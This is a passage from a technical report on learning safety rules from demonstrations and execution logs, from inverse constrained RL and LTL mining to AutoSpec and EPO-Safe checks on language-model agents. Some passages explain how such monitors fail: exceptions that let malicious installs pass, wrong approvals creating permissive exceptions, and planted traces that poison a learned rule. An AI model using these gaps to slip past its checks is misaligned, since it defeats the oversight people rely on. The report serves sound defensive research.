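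| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

The conditions alone allow too much on four of the five tasks, and the rollouts alone forbid everything. Combining them comes closer to the true constraint on average, but the learned rule allows less than the true constraint on every task. The remaining violations show that it still permits some unsafe behaviour.

All of this depends on a known reward. Replacing it with a learned approximation raised violations in HalfCheetah from 54 to 134 steps per episode. Violations fell to 51 when Zhang and colleagues also trained the approximation to match the slope of the true reward, but that requires knowing the true slope.

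The method depends just as much on the expert. In a simpler version, where the form of the constraint is known and only one number is missing, the program estimated HalfCheetah's position limit of −3 as −2.98. The Ant's demonstrations fitted the optimality conditions less well, and the program estimated the same limit as −2.05, which ruled out safe positions between −3 and −2.05. The rollouts have a similar weakness. If the expert is safe but inefficient, other safe behavior can earn more reward, and the program will label it unsafe.

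## Learning temporal rules and automata from recorded traces

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning needs a reward, which software logs rarely contain. Logs do record the order of events, and software engineers have been extracting rules from that order for more than two decades. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) describes a tool that observes running programs and infers how programs should call a software library. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) credits Ammons, Bodík and Larus with the term "specification mining".

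### Common behaviour as correct behaviour

Their example is a network server, which has to create a socket (the operating system's endpoint for a connection), bind it to an address, listen, accept connections, and finally close the socket. The sample program has a bug that makes it return early under a rare condition and leave the socket open. That condition doesn't occur in most runs, so most traces show the correct sequence. A verification tool can then find the bug by checking every path through the code against the mined rule.

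The mining has four stages:

1. A tracer records each call to the library with its arguments and return value.
2. An annotator links each call that creates or changes an object to the later calls that use it. An expert first has to list which arguments change an object and which only use one.
3. An extractor starts from a type of call that the user selects, collects the linked calls around it, and replaces concrete values with standard names. In an office run that touched two folders, this stage would separate the backup and deletions of one folder from those of the other.
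4. A learner builds a probabilistic automaton from these short scenarios, with a frequency on every transition. A program called the corer then removes the transitions that a run is unlikely to take.

For the office agent, the automaton should have two states, "no backup yet" and "backup exists", and allow deletions only in the second. Suppose 3 of 100 recorded runs deleted a file without a backup. The learner adds a rare deletion transition to the first state, and a corer with a 5% cutoff removes it. But if those 3 runs had deleted a temporary file, which needs no backup, the corer would remove this legitimate exception too. If 30 runs had deleted a file without a needed backup, the unsafe transition would stay.

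Ammons and colleagues also consider a stricter version of the problem, which keeps the purity assumption and also assumes that every correct scenario eventually appears. Gold's result rules out a reliable learner even then. They therefore assume only that correct scenarios are probable and incorrect ones improbable, which also gives the learner a way to handle errors. This version has no efficient general solution either, so their learner takes whichever step looks best at the time, without any guarantee.

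The researchers tested the tool on programs for X11, a windowing system. A written convention says that a program taking control of the copy-and-paste selection must pass on the timestamp of the event that triggered it. When they trained the tool on all the traces, it did not find this rule because several programs broke the convention. They then started from one program's trace and checked 15 others against the mined rule, one at a time. An expert examined each trace that did not fit and either added it to the training set or rejected it. The expert rejected five, two for bugs and three for harmless departures, and the final automaton closely matched the convention.

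The experiment is therefore better evidence for human review than for the idea that common behaviour is correct. The training set was too small for the corer, so the expert also chose by hand which states to keep. Ammons and colleagues later compared these choices with the corer's, and they matched on 22 of 27 states.

### Fitting every label

Exact learning of LTL formulas ignores frequency and must fit every label. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, search for the smallest formula that fits all the labels, measuring size by the number of distinct subformulas. "Not $d$" has size 2 because its subformulas are $d$ and "not $d$" itself.

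For each size $n$, their program poses a satisfiability problem, a list of yes-or-no variables with conditions on them. A solver either finds values that meet all the conditions or proves that none exist. Some variables describe an unknown formula with $n$ numbered parts: which symbol or operator each part is, and which earlier parts it applies to. Others, written $y^w_{i,t}$, state whether part $i$ holds at step $t$ of trace $w$. The full problem is

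$$\Phi_n=\Phi_n^{\text{syntax}}\wedge\bigwedge_{w\in P}\big(\Phi_n^{w}\wedge y^{w}_{n,1}\big)\wedge\bigwedge_{w\in N}\big(\Phi_n^{w}\wedge\neg y^{w}_{n,1}\big).$$

$P$ and $N$ are the safe and unsafe traces. $\Phi_n^{\text{syntax}}$ requires the parts to form a proper formula, and $\Phi_n^{w}$ requires the $y$ variables to follow the meaning of the operators. For example, if part 3 is "not" applied to part 2, $y^w_{3,t}$ must be the opposite of $y^w_{2,t}$ at every step. The last part is the whole formula, so it must be true at step 1 of every safe trace and false at step 1 of every unsafe one. The program starts at $n=1$, adds 1 whenever the solver finds no solution, and returns the first formula that fits.

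Take the four office runs from the earlier table. "List, back up, delete" and "list, read" are safe, while "list, delete, back up" and "list, delete" are unsafe. As before, $b$ marks a backup and $d$ a deletion. The search also uses the operator "next", which requires a statement to hold at the following step. The last column of this table adds a fifth run, which comes in later:

| Formula | Size | List, back up, delete | List, read | List, delete, back up | List, delete | List, read, delete |
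|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct label* | | *Safe* | *Safe* | *Unsafe* | *Unsafe* | *Unsafe* |
| $d$ | 1 | False | False | False | False | False |
| Not $d$ | 2 | True | True | True | True | True |
| Eventually $b$ | 2 | True | False | True | False | False |
| Next $b$ | 2 | True | False | False | False | False |
| Not next $d$ | 3 | True | True | False | False | True |
| If eventually $d$, then next $b$ | 5 | True | True | False | False | False |
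| Not (not $b$ until $d$) | 5 | True | True | False | False | False |

At size 1 the only candidates are $b$ and $d$. Both are false at the first step of every run, so they reject the safe runs. At size 2 the solver can put "not", "next", "eventually" or "always" in front of either symbol, and none of the eight resulting formulas fits. At size 3 it finds "not next $d$". For example, in "list, delete", $d$ is false and then true, so "next $d$" is true at step 1 and its negation is false, which matches the run's label.

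The program would stop here and return a rule that bans deletion at the second step and allows it everywhere else. "Next not $d$" fits equally well, but it rejects any one-step run, because such a run has no next step. Neider and Gavran's method does not rank formulas of the same size.

Adding the fifth run, "list, read, delete", with the label "unsafe" eliminates both formulas. Any formula that fits must now include $b$, because this run and the safe run "list, back up, delete" both delete at the same step. No formula of size 3 or 4 fits. The real rule has size 5 and can be written as "not (not $b$ until $d$)", which means the agent never deletes without an earlier backup. But the solver may instead return "if eventually $d$, then next $b$", which has the same size and requires any run with a deletion to back up at the second step.

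This kind of search becomes slow as formulas and datasets grow. Bathie and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for restricted parts of LTL, so no known method is fast on every instance. In Neider and Gavran's tests, the exact search often ran out of time on samples of more than 2,000 traces. They also tried solving small subsets exactly and combining the resulting formulas in a decision tree, which was faster but produced formulas that were on average 1.41 times as large.

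Bathie and colleagues' tool Bolt lists all formulas up to a modest size and then combines them using only "and" and "or". It was more than 100 times faster than earlier tools on 70% of the benchmarks, and its formulas were no larger than theirs in 98% of cases. However fast it runs, an exact learner still has to fit any wrong labels in the data. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) summarises a variant that is allowed to misclassify a chosen share of the traces.

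### Asking about the run that separates two rules

Labeling the trace "list, read, back up, delete" would break the tie at size 5. The real rule allows it, but the accidental one forbids it because the backup comes at the third step. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) automates the search for such traces. The learner keeps every formula that fits the labels so far and constructs a trace that one of them allows and another forbids. A person then labels the trace as acceptable or unacceptable, without having to read any formulas. Each label eliminates at least one formula, and often many more.

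In tests with a simulated teacher, starting from ten labelled traces, the learner identified all 36 target rules when it compared all the remaining formulas. It needed 6.2 further questions on average when any sequence of events could occur, and 2.5 when the traces had to be possible in a given environment. The learner can also request a hint in plain English, such as whether something required is missing. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%, and wrong hints never prevented success when the learner used them only to decide which formulas to compare first. A wrong label is more serious, because the learner deletes every formula that disagrees with it, possibly including the true one.

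### The tightest small formula

When all the traces are safe, Roy and colleagues look for the tightest formula within a size limit, meaning one that permits as little as possible. One version of their algorithm starts with the formula "true" and repeatedly uses a solver to find another formula that fits the safe traces. If the new formula is strictly tighter, it replaces the current one. If it allows a trace that the current formula forbids, the program adds that trace as an artificial negative example, so the solver can't return the same formula again.

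The size limit has to suit the rule. Suppose each of the 100 office runs starts by listing the folder. The real rule has size 5, and adding "and not $b$" gives a formula of size 6 that also bans a backup at the first step. All 100 runs satisfy this longer formula, and it permits less than the real rule. With a limit of 6, the learner therefore has to reject the real rule and return another, perhaps one that bans a backup at the first step.

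Even when every training trace is correct, a learner that prefers tight formulas can choose one that permits too much. Roy and colleagues took 12 common LTL patterns, generated 10,000 satisfying traces from each, and tried to recover the pattern. Their better algorithm found a formula at least as strict as the true one in 5 of the 12 cases. In the other 7, the learned formula allowed some behaviour that the true one forbids. To save time, the algorithm compared formulas only on traces of up to eight steps, so it did not always find the tightest formula.

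### Boxes around safe behaviour

A readable rule can be a decision tree instead of a temporal formula. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) describe each step of a demonstration by a list of numbers, such as position and speed. They use a tree to draw boxes around the values that occur, and the learned rule forbids everything outside the final boxes. "One-class" means that the tree needs only safe examples. At each branch, the program estimates how densely the data lie along each dimension, splits the data into intervals around the density peaks, and keeps the dimension that gives the cleanest split.

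In their navigation example, an agent travels from the lower left to the upper right of a square, around a forbidden area. The tree produces two boxes, and the corresponding rule has six clauses. To prune the rule, the program counts how often a new agent breaks each clause while training under it, and drops the clauses the agent rarely breaks, on the grounds that they cover places with little reward. The one remaining clause forbids any position with $x$ between 0.1 and 0.7 and $y$ above 0.3. A person can easily check this clause, but a dropped clause may matter to an agent with a different task.

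Baert and colleagues base their safety argument on Lindner and colleagues' result about convex sets. They state that a union of boxes is convex, but it generally isn't. The two boxes in the navigation example form an L, and the straight line between its ends crosses the forbidden area. The guarantee for mixtures of safe policies therefore does not carry over.

The method still worked in simulation, where two kinds of robot had to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding hazards. Agents trained with the learned rules came close to the expert in both reward and violations. Baert and colleagues note that the demonstrations limit how well the agents can do, and the experts did poorly at pushing.

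Rules transferred fairly well between robots doing the same task but badly between tasks. When a simple robot pushed boxes under rules learned from the goal task, its safety cost was 54.5, compared with 26.2 under rules learned from pushing. The rules learned from pushing were too strict for the goal task, where the robot's reward fell from 13.9 to 0.5.

The tree takes one step at a time as input, so it can express the backup rule only if each recorded step includes whether a backup already exists. The recorded steps would then include deletions with a backup and other actions with or without one, but no deletions without a backup.

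### Rules about data and about chance

LTL formulas are built from statements that are true or false, but many logs contain numbers. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell et al., 2026) presents a method for learning rules that compare and update such values. One test uses FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a grid to a goal without stepping into holes. The traces contain only coordinates. The program first finds operations that explain how the values change, such as adding 1 to the player's position. It then checks at each step whether values are equal or one is larger, and passes the results to an extended version of Bolt. Bolt searches for one rule about what must eventually happen and another about what must always hold.

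From two successful and two failed games, it correctly learned that the player must reach the goal, but its safety rule was "never move up". That rule separated the four games, just as "not next $d$" separated the four office runs. An agent following it walked straight down into a hole. Kouteili and colleagues added that failure to the data, and the next rule covered two of the three holes. The agent fell into the third, and after one more update the rule was correct. The two falls were harmless in a game, but an office agent that learned this way would lose files.

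Rules mined from 12 successful and 12 failed games were enough to win on all 50 test boards, including boards with new layouts and sizes. The best imitation methods won 42 of 50 after 1,000 games, though they learned only from successful ones. The variety of the training data also mattered. In CliffWalking, a similar game, rules learned from a single board with a low cliff led to wins in only 17 of 50 games when the board and cliff height varied.

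Other rules concern how often something happens. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote et al., 2025) presents PriTL, which learns such rules from models of whole policies labelled good or bad. It generates LTL formulas, calculates the probability that each policy satisfies them, and looks for a threshold that separates the two groups. For example, if two good office policies back up before deleting with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.93, and a bad one does so with probability 0.6, then "at least 0.9" separates them. In two case studies, on policies from reinforcement learning and on variants of a probabilistic protocol, PriTL found short formulas that described the differences. However, it needs a full probabilistic model of each policy, and a log of 100 runs provides only an estimate of that model.

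### The vocabulary of the trace

All these learners choose among rules that their vocabulary, including its operators, can express. Neider and Gavran point out that a user can easily add weak until to their search. With it, the office rule becomes "not $d$ weak-until $b$", which has size 4. Every formula of that size that fits the five labelled runs has the same meaning, so the accidental rule about the second step no longer ties with the real one.

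The learned rules also depend on how a log represents its data. Kouteili and colleagues gave an ordinary LTL learner the FrozenLake coordinates as separate binary digits. The information was the same, but the learner produced formulas such as "eventually, bit 1 of $x$ is true", which separate the training games but contain no useful information about holes. In the X11 experiment, the rule concerned an event's timestamp, so Ammons and colleagues' tracer had to record the fields inside each event as well as the names of the calls.

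If the office log records deletions but not backups, "list, back up, delete" and "list, read, delete" become the same trace. The first is safe and the second is unsafe, so no formula can fit both labels, and Neider and Gavran's search would never stop. The engineers would at least notice that something was wrong. They would get no such warning from a learner with only safe traces, because its rule must accept the safe run and would therefore accept the unsafe one too. Roy and Huang's questions wouldn't help either, because their learner builds each question from a fixed list of propositions that would not include backups.

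## Learning rules for language-model agents from their execution logs

The logs of language-model agents suit a rule learner well. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking how agents use tools, describes a run as a list of tool calls, each with its tool name, arguments, result and position. The traces that Ma and colleagues use also have separate entries for before and after an action, and users' approvals and rejections can serve as labels. Ammons, Bodík and Larus had no such labels for their software traces and needed an expert to judge the unusual ones. However, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the value of checking traces depends as much on what they record as on the rule language.

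### Checking a call before it runs

AgentSpec, the rule language of Wang and colleagues, connects to an agent framework such as LangChain and checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often receives money, so this transfer needs no extra check. But the agent might one day confuse him with a colleague of the same name. In AgentSpec's format, the rule is:

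| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to make a transfer |
| Check | The recipient is not a family member |
| Enforcement | Ask the user to inspect the transfer |

The check uses a predicate, a small program that takes the event as input and returns true or false. If the recipient is not a family member, AgentSpec pauses the agent until the user approves or cancels the transfer. A rule can also make a language model re-examine the plan.

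With hand-written rules, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions in a set of household-robot tasks. Each check took milliseconds. Dantas and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as moderate, a rating they give to unreplicated work that uses curated benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write the rules. For household robots, 95.56% of the cases its rules flagged were really unsafe (precision), but the rules flagged only 70.96% of the unsafe cases (recall). Newer models would probably do better, but rules written from a description still aren't based on evidence of how the agent behaves in practice.

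Few researchers had learned rules from agents' logs by the middle of 2026. Dantas and colleagues surveyed the field with a systematic search that ended on 29 May. Eight studies in their survey deal with specifications. Five of these translate English into temporal logic, and none learns rules from an agent's logs. Dantas and colleagues describe automated mining from demonstrations as "nascent" and list mining labelled agent traces as a topic for future research. A less systematic search up to 30 August added four studies, none on this topic. However, a repeat of the search in September found 11 relevant studies that the survey had missed.

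Newer work has started to fill this gap. *SHE* (August 2026) describes a bank of safety rules derived from an agent's trajectories. Each rule's record includes the condition that triggers it, a harmless exception, and the identifiers of its supporting trajectories, so a reviewer can trace the rule back to its evidence. Ma and colleagues released AutoSpec two months earlier.

### How AutoSpec edits a rule

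AutoSpec edits expert-written rules so that they agree better with traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules must be in AgentSpec's language, and each domain needs a library of 16 to 24 predicates. The predicates for code include "runs a destructive command" and "involves a system file", and those for household robots include "near a danger zone" and "carrying liquid".

AutoSpec applies each rule to one event at a time and classifies a run as unsafe if any rule fires on any event. This lets it learn from labels on whole runs, so a supervisor only has to say that a run went wrong, without finding the step that caused it.

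The program repeats four steps:

1. Apply the current rules to every trace and collect the mistakes. A missed unsafe trace means the rules are too narrow, and a wrongly flagged safe trace means they are too broad.
2. Find predicates that separate the missed traces from the wrongly flagged ones. For this, AutoSpec uses inductive logic programming (ILP), a method that learns logical rules from examples. The solver looks for the combination with the fewest predicates that holds on every missed trace and on none of the wrongly flagged ones.
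3. Turn these predicates into candidate edits.
4. Score each candidate on all the labelled traces. If the best one beats the current rules, adopt it and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The program also stops when it reaches a target score or a fixed number of rounds. It has four kinds of edit, shown here on a rule about deleting files:

| Edit | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | Flag a deletion only if it involves a system file | Fewer false alarms |
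| Add an exception | Flag a deletion unless the file is temporary | Fewer false alarms |
| Remove a condition | Flag deletions whether or not they involve a system file | Fewer missed dangers |
| Add a branch | Also flag a Python function that deletes whole folders | Fewer missed dangers |

A candidate may combine several edits, because an edit that catches a missed danger can cause new false alarms. When Ma and colleagues allowed only one edit at a time, the score on code fell from 0.98 to 0.72.

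The acceptance score for a rule set $\mathcal R$ is a list of four numbers:

$$S(\mathcal R)=\big(F_1,\ \text{precision},\ -U,\ -|\mathcal R|\big),\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

$TP$ is the number of unsafe traces the rules flag, $FP$ the number of safe traces they flag, and $FN$ the number of unsafe traces they miss. AutoSpec ranks first by $F_1$ and breaks ties by higher precision, then fewer unresolved mistakes $U$, then fewer rules.

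$F_1$ gives a missed danger the same weight as a false alarm. Suppose 40 traces are unsafe. One rule set catches all 40 but raises 10 false alarms, so its $F_1$ is 0.89. Another raises no false alarms but misses 3 unsafe traces, so its $F_1$ is 0.96, and AutoSpec selects it. For an agent that can delete files, most people would rather have the 10 false alarms than the 3 missed dangers. When two rule sets have equal $F_1$, AutoSpec selects the one with higher precision, which has lower recall and so misses more unsafe traces.

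### A rule about network calls

Ma and colleagues illustrate the process with 10 unsafe and 15 safe scripts. The starting rule flags every network call, including calls from safe scripts that download software with a package manager. The ILP solver finds that the predicate "uses a package manager" identifies these scripts, and AutoSpec adds it as an exception, which raises precision to 0.75.

One unsafe script still gets through. It steals credentials and reaches the network by starting another program, so the predicate for network calls never becomes true. In the second round, the solver finds that this script reads credentials and contacts an external host, and AutoSpec adds a branch for that combination. The final rule flags an event if

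$$(\text{network call}\wedge\neg\,\text{package manager})\ \vee\ (\text{reads credentials}\wedge\text{external host}).$$

After the first round, the rule catches 9 of the 10 unsafe scripts, so a precision of 0.75 implies 3 remaining false alarms and an $F_1$ of 0.82. Catching the tenth script without adding a false alarm raises $F_1$ to 0.87. Because of the exception, a script that uses a package manager to install malicious software now passes unless it also reads credentials, and the score will not reflect this until somebody labels such a trace.

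The example also shows that order is hard to express in AutoSpec's rules. The predicates in a branch must all hold on the same event, but Ma and colleagues say that this script reads the credentials at one step and contacts the host at another. The branch can therefore fire only if one of its predicates depends on earlier events. Ma and colleagues allow such predicates, but leave temporal operators like those of LTL to future work.

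The office rule needs the same kind of predicate. AutoSpec could start from "flag every deletion" and add the exception "unless a backup exists", but only if an engineer had already put "a backup exists" in the library. Without that predicate, no sequence of edits produces the right rule. Ma and colleagues suggest using the mistakes that remain after learning to decide which predicates to add.

### How well the edited rules work

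The main experiment used 291 traces. Of the 191 code traces, 91 were unsafe runs based on a public benchmark and 100 were safe runs generated with GPT-5.1-Codex. The other 100 came from simulated household robots, and 52 of those were unsafe. Ma and colleagues compared AutoSpec with the experts' original rules, with a language model that classified traces after seeing five examples of each kind, and with a version of AutoSpec that ranked predicates by simple statistics instead of ILP:

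| Method | Code: false alarms | Code: missed | Code: $F_1$ | Robots: false alarms | Robots: missed | Robots: $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 31 | 1 | 0.698 | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| Language-model classifier | 0 | 12 | 0.813 | 9 | 4 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec without ILP | 0 | 26 | 0.480 | 0 | 26 | 0.667 |
| AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 0.980 | 4 | 3 | 0.933 |

The expert rules interrupted too much harmless code but missed two thirds of the robots' unsafe runs. AutoSpec corrected the first problem in four rounds and the second in five.

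Ma and colleagues say these results come from traces not used in training, but the robot figures don't fit that description. AutoSpec's 3 misses at a recall of 0.942 imply 52 unsafe traces, which is the number in the whole dataset. Its final scores on the traces used for refinement are also exactly 0.980 and 0.933. The code figures are inconsistent with each other. The other methods' errors imply a test set with 38 unsafe traces, while AutoSpec's 2 false alarms at its stated precision of 0.96 imply 48.

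A separate experiment is a better guide to how the rules perform on new tasks. Ma and colleagues learned rules from a random 70% of the tasks and used the other 30% to represent later tasks. $F_1$ on these held-out tasks was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots, compared with 0.973 and 0.889 on the learning tasks. The robot rules had a precision of 0.800 and a recall of 0.889 on the held-out tasks, so about one flag in five was a false alarm and about one unsafe run in nine was missed. Because the split was random, the held-out tasks came from the same benchmarks and involved the same tools. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the rules would work with a new tool or model, although Ma and colleagues built AutoSpec for such changes.

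The safe and unsafe code traces were probably easier to separate than real ones, because the prompts for the safe runs called for operations that resembled the unsafe ones but did not trigger the security predicates, which are the building blocks of the rules. The code traces also averaged only 1.4 events, compared with 5.1 for the robot traces, so they barely test rules that depend on earlier events.

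Ma and colleagues also asked ten people with experience of building or deploying machine-learning systems to compare AutoSpec's rules with the explanations of the language-model classifier. In each of four scenarios, the participants saw a trace, its correct label and both explanations, and rated them from 1 to 5:

| Quality | AutoSpec | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 4.97 | 3.45 |
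| Easy to modify | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trustworthy enough to deploy | 4.80 | 2.77 |

Participants preferred AutoSpec in 101 of 120 comparisons and rated the two equally in the other 19. They could point to the predicate that fired and suggest an exact change to it, but doubted that changing the classifier's prompt would have only the intended effect. But the study measured opinions, and participants already knew the right answer. It did not test whether they could find a fault in a rule, which people often failed to do in Siu, Leahy and Mann's experiment.

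People supplied all the labels. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that AutoSpec depends on human labels, but they did not test it with wrong ones. AutoSpec treats each disagreement with a label as a mistake in the rules, so if a person mistakenly approves an unsafe action, AutoSpec can add an exception that allows it.

### Milestones from a few passing runs

A company may have no rejected runs, only a few that it knows succeeded. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) presents a method developed at Microsoft that learns from 2 to 10 such runs. The method looks for the states that every successful run has to pass through.

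In one example, an agent opens the code editor VS Code and searches for some text. The program turns each run into a chain of screenshots joined by actions, then merges screenshots that show the same situation. It compares images numerically and, when the result is unclear, asks a multimodal language model whether the difference matters. In the merged graph, some paths include a loading screen and others don't, so the program treats that screen as optional. It treats the editor's main window as essential because every path to the search results goes through it. Compiler designers call such a point a dominator.

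A new run passes if it contains all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right final state. In a test with three training runs, the method correctly sorted 25 new runs, of which 11 were correct and 14 had failed. The agent's own reports of success or failure were right 82.2% of the time. The method was less reliable at finding the cause of a failure, recognising 8 of 11 product bugs and 1 of 3 agent errors. The experiment was narrow, since all the product bugs came from running the same task on a machine without the necessary editor extension.

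The method's main limitation for safety is that it allows any extra step between the essential ones. Suppose three office runs each list a folder, back it up and delete a file, which makes all three steps essential. The run "list, delete, back up, delete" contains them in the right order and ends correctly, so it passes even though the first deletion came before the backup. A run that only lists and reads would fail. Sharma and colleagues designed the method to check whether an agent has finished its task, and it detects missing steps much better than forbidden ones.

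The method also assumes that its training runs are correct. With only three runs, one that skipped the backup but was still counted as correct would make the backup optional.

### Rules from one-bit warnings

Sometimes a reviewer or a monitor can tell that an action was dangerous but not why. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests whether a language model can work out a rule from such warnings. The method, EPO-Safe, tells the model how its environment works and what earns reward, but nothing about safety. In each round the model makes several attempts at the task. After each attempt it receives one bit per step, indicating whether that step was dangerous. It then compares the attempts, guesses what caused the warnings, and rewrites a short list of rules that becomes part of its prompt for the next round. Only these rules carry over between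 rounds, and the model itself doesn't change.

One of the test environments is a small grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box down is the quickest solution and earns 45 points, but it leaves the box stuck in a corner. A detour that pushes the box sideways earns 43. A second score, hidden from the model, is 35 for the quick route and 43 for the detour. After one round, the model had written that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and entering it from the west was safe.

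Gallego tested five such grids with three rounds of three attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings in the last round was zero in every grid. In five text scenarios, including a database migration and a software deployment, both Claude and Gemini 3 Flash reached zero warnings by the second round.

The warnings were essential to this result. In a comparison, the model reflected in the same way but received only its reward. On a track where it should have driven clockwise, it began with the safe route, but its reflections led it to abandon that route, and its hidden score fell from 20 to −10 in two rounds.

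One objection is that anyone who can build a reliable warning system already knows the rule and could write it down. Gallego replies that recognising a dangerous action is easier than explaining the danger or saying what to do instead. This is convincing for a human reviewer who sees the box stuck in a corner, but less so for the office agent, because a monitor that flags every deletion without a backup already contains the rule.

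Gallego's warnings were also immediate and, in the main experiments, always correct. When a further test gave each safe step a 50% chance of a false warning, the hidden score fell by 15% on average, but by 59% in the worst grid. On the racing track, a false-alarm rate of only 5% led to a negative hidden score, although the model coped with higher rates, perhaps because it saw too few false warnings at 5% to start discounting them. Gallego did not test missed warnings but expects them to do more harm, since the model can filter out false alarms by comparing attempts but has no evidence of a danger that triggered no warning.

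EPO-Safe learns only about dangers that the agent has run into, so an office agent should learn on copies of files. EPO-Safe's rules can also be too specific. For one grid, the model wrote an exact sequence of eight moves, which would be useless on another map. The rules are only text in a prompt, so nothing forces the agent to obey them until someone turns them into checks for an engine like AgentSpec.

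### Automata that describe what agents do

Most logs contain successful and failed runs but no judgement of individual steps. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build one automaton from all the runs. They first reduce each message to an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and combine the runs into a tree in which runs with the same beginning share a branch. They then merge all points in the tree that follow the same activity, which leaves one state per activity plus a starting state. Finally, they usually drop transitions that occur only once in the log.

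On 12 public datasets, this method produced automata with 7 to 43 states, each in less than a second. One automaton, built from the runs of four language models on the same customer-service tasks, could reproduce the runs of each model. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's behaviour more than the choice of model does.

The automata also help predict failure. Cho and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scores would give 0.5, and their best result was 0.94. This part of the method does need labels, which record whether a run completed its task, not whether it was safe.

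The automaton has no forbidden states, so it describes what agents have done rather than what they are allowed to do. It would fail as a safety rule even if every recorded run were safe. Suppose the log contains many runs of "list, back up, read, delete" and many of "list, read". The merged automaton has a single state for "read", which can follow "list" and lead to "delete". It therefore accepts "list, read, delete", which deletes without a backup. More safe runs would not help, because each state records only the latest activity. An engineer could include the backup in the names of the activities, but only if they already knew that backups matter.

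Dropping rare transitions can also remove legitimate steps, as it could with Ammons, Bodík and Larus's tool. If such a step occurs in 1% of runs, at most once per run, it has only a 26% chance of appearing at least twice in 100 runs, so the automaton will probably leave it out.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) combines a learned automaton, which estimates the risk of failure in customer-service runs, with a hand-written rule that requires the agent to read data between any two changes it makes. Adding the rule raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, from 0.457 to 0.510. The automaton had evidently not learned everything in the rule from the traces. Other rules came from the company policies the agents were supposed to follow. Five successful runs broke one of these rules even though the software had accepted every call, so a learner that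 labelled every successful run as safe would have mislabelled all five.

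## What counts as contaminated data

A dataset is contaminated if it contains traces whose content or label misrepresents what the true specification permits. The true specification is the rule people intend, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, labelling the five rule-breaking customer-service runs as safe would contaminate the dataset.

In this report, a contaminated trace is a problem because it gives the learner false evidence about a rule. In machine learning, "contamination" more often means benchmark leakage, where test questions end up in a model's training data and the correct answers leaked with them make its score overstate its ability.

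For labelled traces, the definition fits in one line. Let $x_i$ be a trace as recorded, $y_i$ its label, and $\varphi^*(x_i)$ the label that the true specification would give that record. The contamination rate of $n$ traces is the share on which the two labels disagree:

$$\rho=\frac1n\,\big|\{\,i: y_i\neq\varphi^*(x_i)\,\}\big|.$$

In a dataset of positive traces only, every $y_i$ is "safe". Suppose 3 of the 40 office runs with a deletion had skipped the backup. The contamination rate across all 100 runs would be 3%, but the other 60 runs could not have broken the rule because they had no deletion. Among the 40 runs with a deletion, the rate would be 7.5%, which is a better measure of how reliable the evidence about deletions is.

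Calculating $\rho$ requires the true specification, and nobody has one for human behaviour. For this reason, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does not use real drivers as demonstrators. It adds known constraints to simulated environments, trains experts to obey them, and marks every run that breaks one. Any contamination rate for human data measures how often the data disagrees with somebody's written version of the rule.

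### Six ways a trace can mislead

| Kind | Example | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Violating demonstration | The agent deletes a file without a backup, in a log that the company offers as safe | The behaviour breaks the rule |
| Wrong label | A supervisor rejects a correct clean-up by clicking the wrong button | The judgement is mistaken |
| Corrupted or incomplete record | The agent makes a backup, but the logger loses the entry | The record differs from what happened |
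| Safe but inefficient behaviour | A driver takes a long way round although the short road is safe | The learner assumes that the driver had to |
| Behaviour safe only in an unrecorded context | A police officer waves a car through a red light, and the dataset covers only cars and signals | The record omits what made the behaviour acceptable |
| Planted trace | Someone adds runs that delete the "Contracts" folder without a backup and marks them safe | A person wants the learner to get the rule wrong |

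A learner cannot distinguish a violating demonstration from an unsafe run mislabelled as safe. Unlike a violating demonstration, a wrong label can also make safe behaviour look unsafe.

Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, point out that earlier work on noisy data for LTL learning mostly deals with wrong labels and assumes that the traces are intact. They treat sensor faults and lost data separately, and measure the damage by Hamming distance, the number of true-or-false entries that differ between two traces. If the office logger keeps a step but loses the mark for "backup", the distance is 1, and a safe run now looks like a violation. If the logger drops the whole step, the trace becomes shorter and Hamming distance no longer applies, because it compares only traces of equal length. Some damage, such as losing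 the entry for "list the folder", doesn't change whether the run obeys the backup rule.

Inefficient behaviour satisfies the condition in the formula, because a needlessly long route is still safe and correctly labelled. It misleads only learners, such as ICRL, that assume the expert chose the best permitted route.

When a context is unrecorded, the logger works as designed but has no field for a fact that the label depends on. Suppose a separate program copies the company's folders every night, so the staff accept deletions the next morning. The log contains "list, delete" with the label "safe". Adding a field for the nightly copy would remove the contamination without changing the behaviour or the label.

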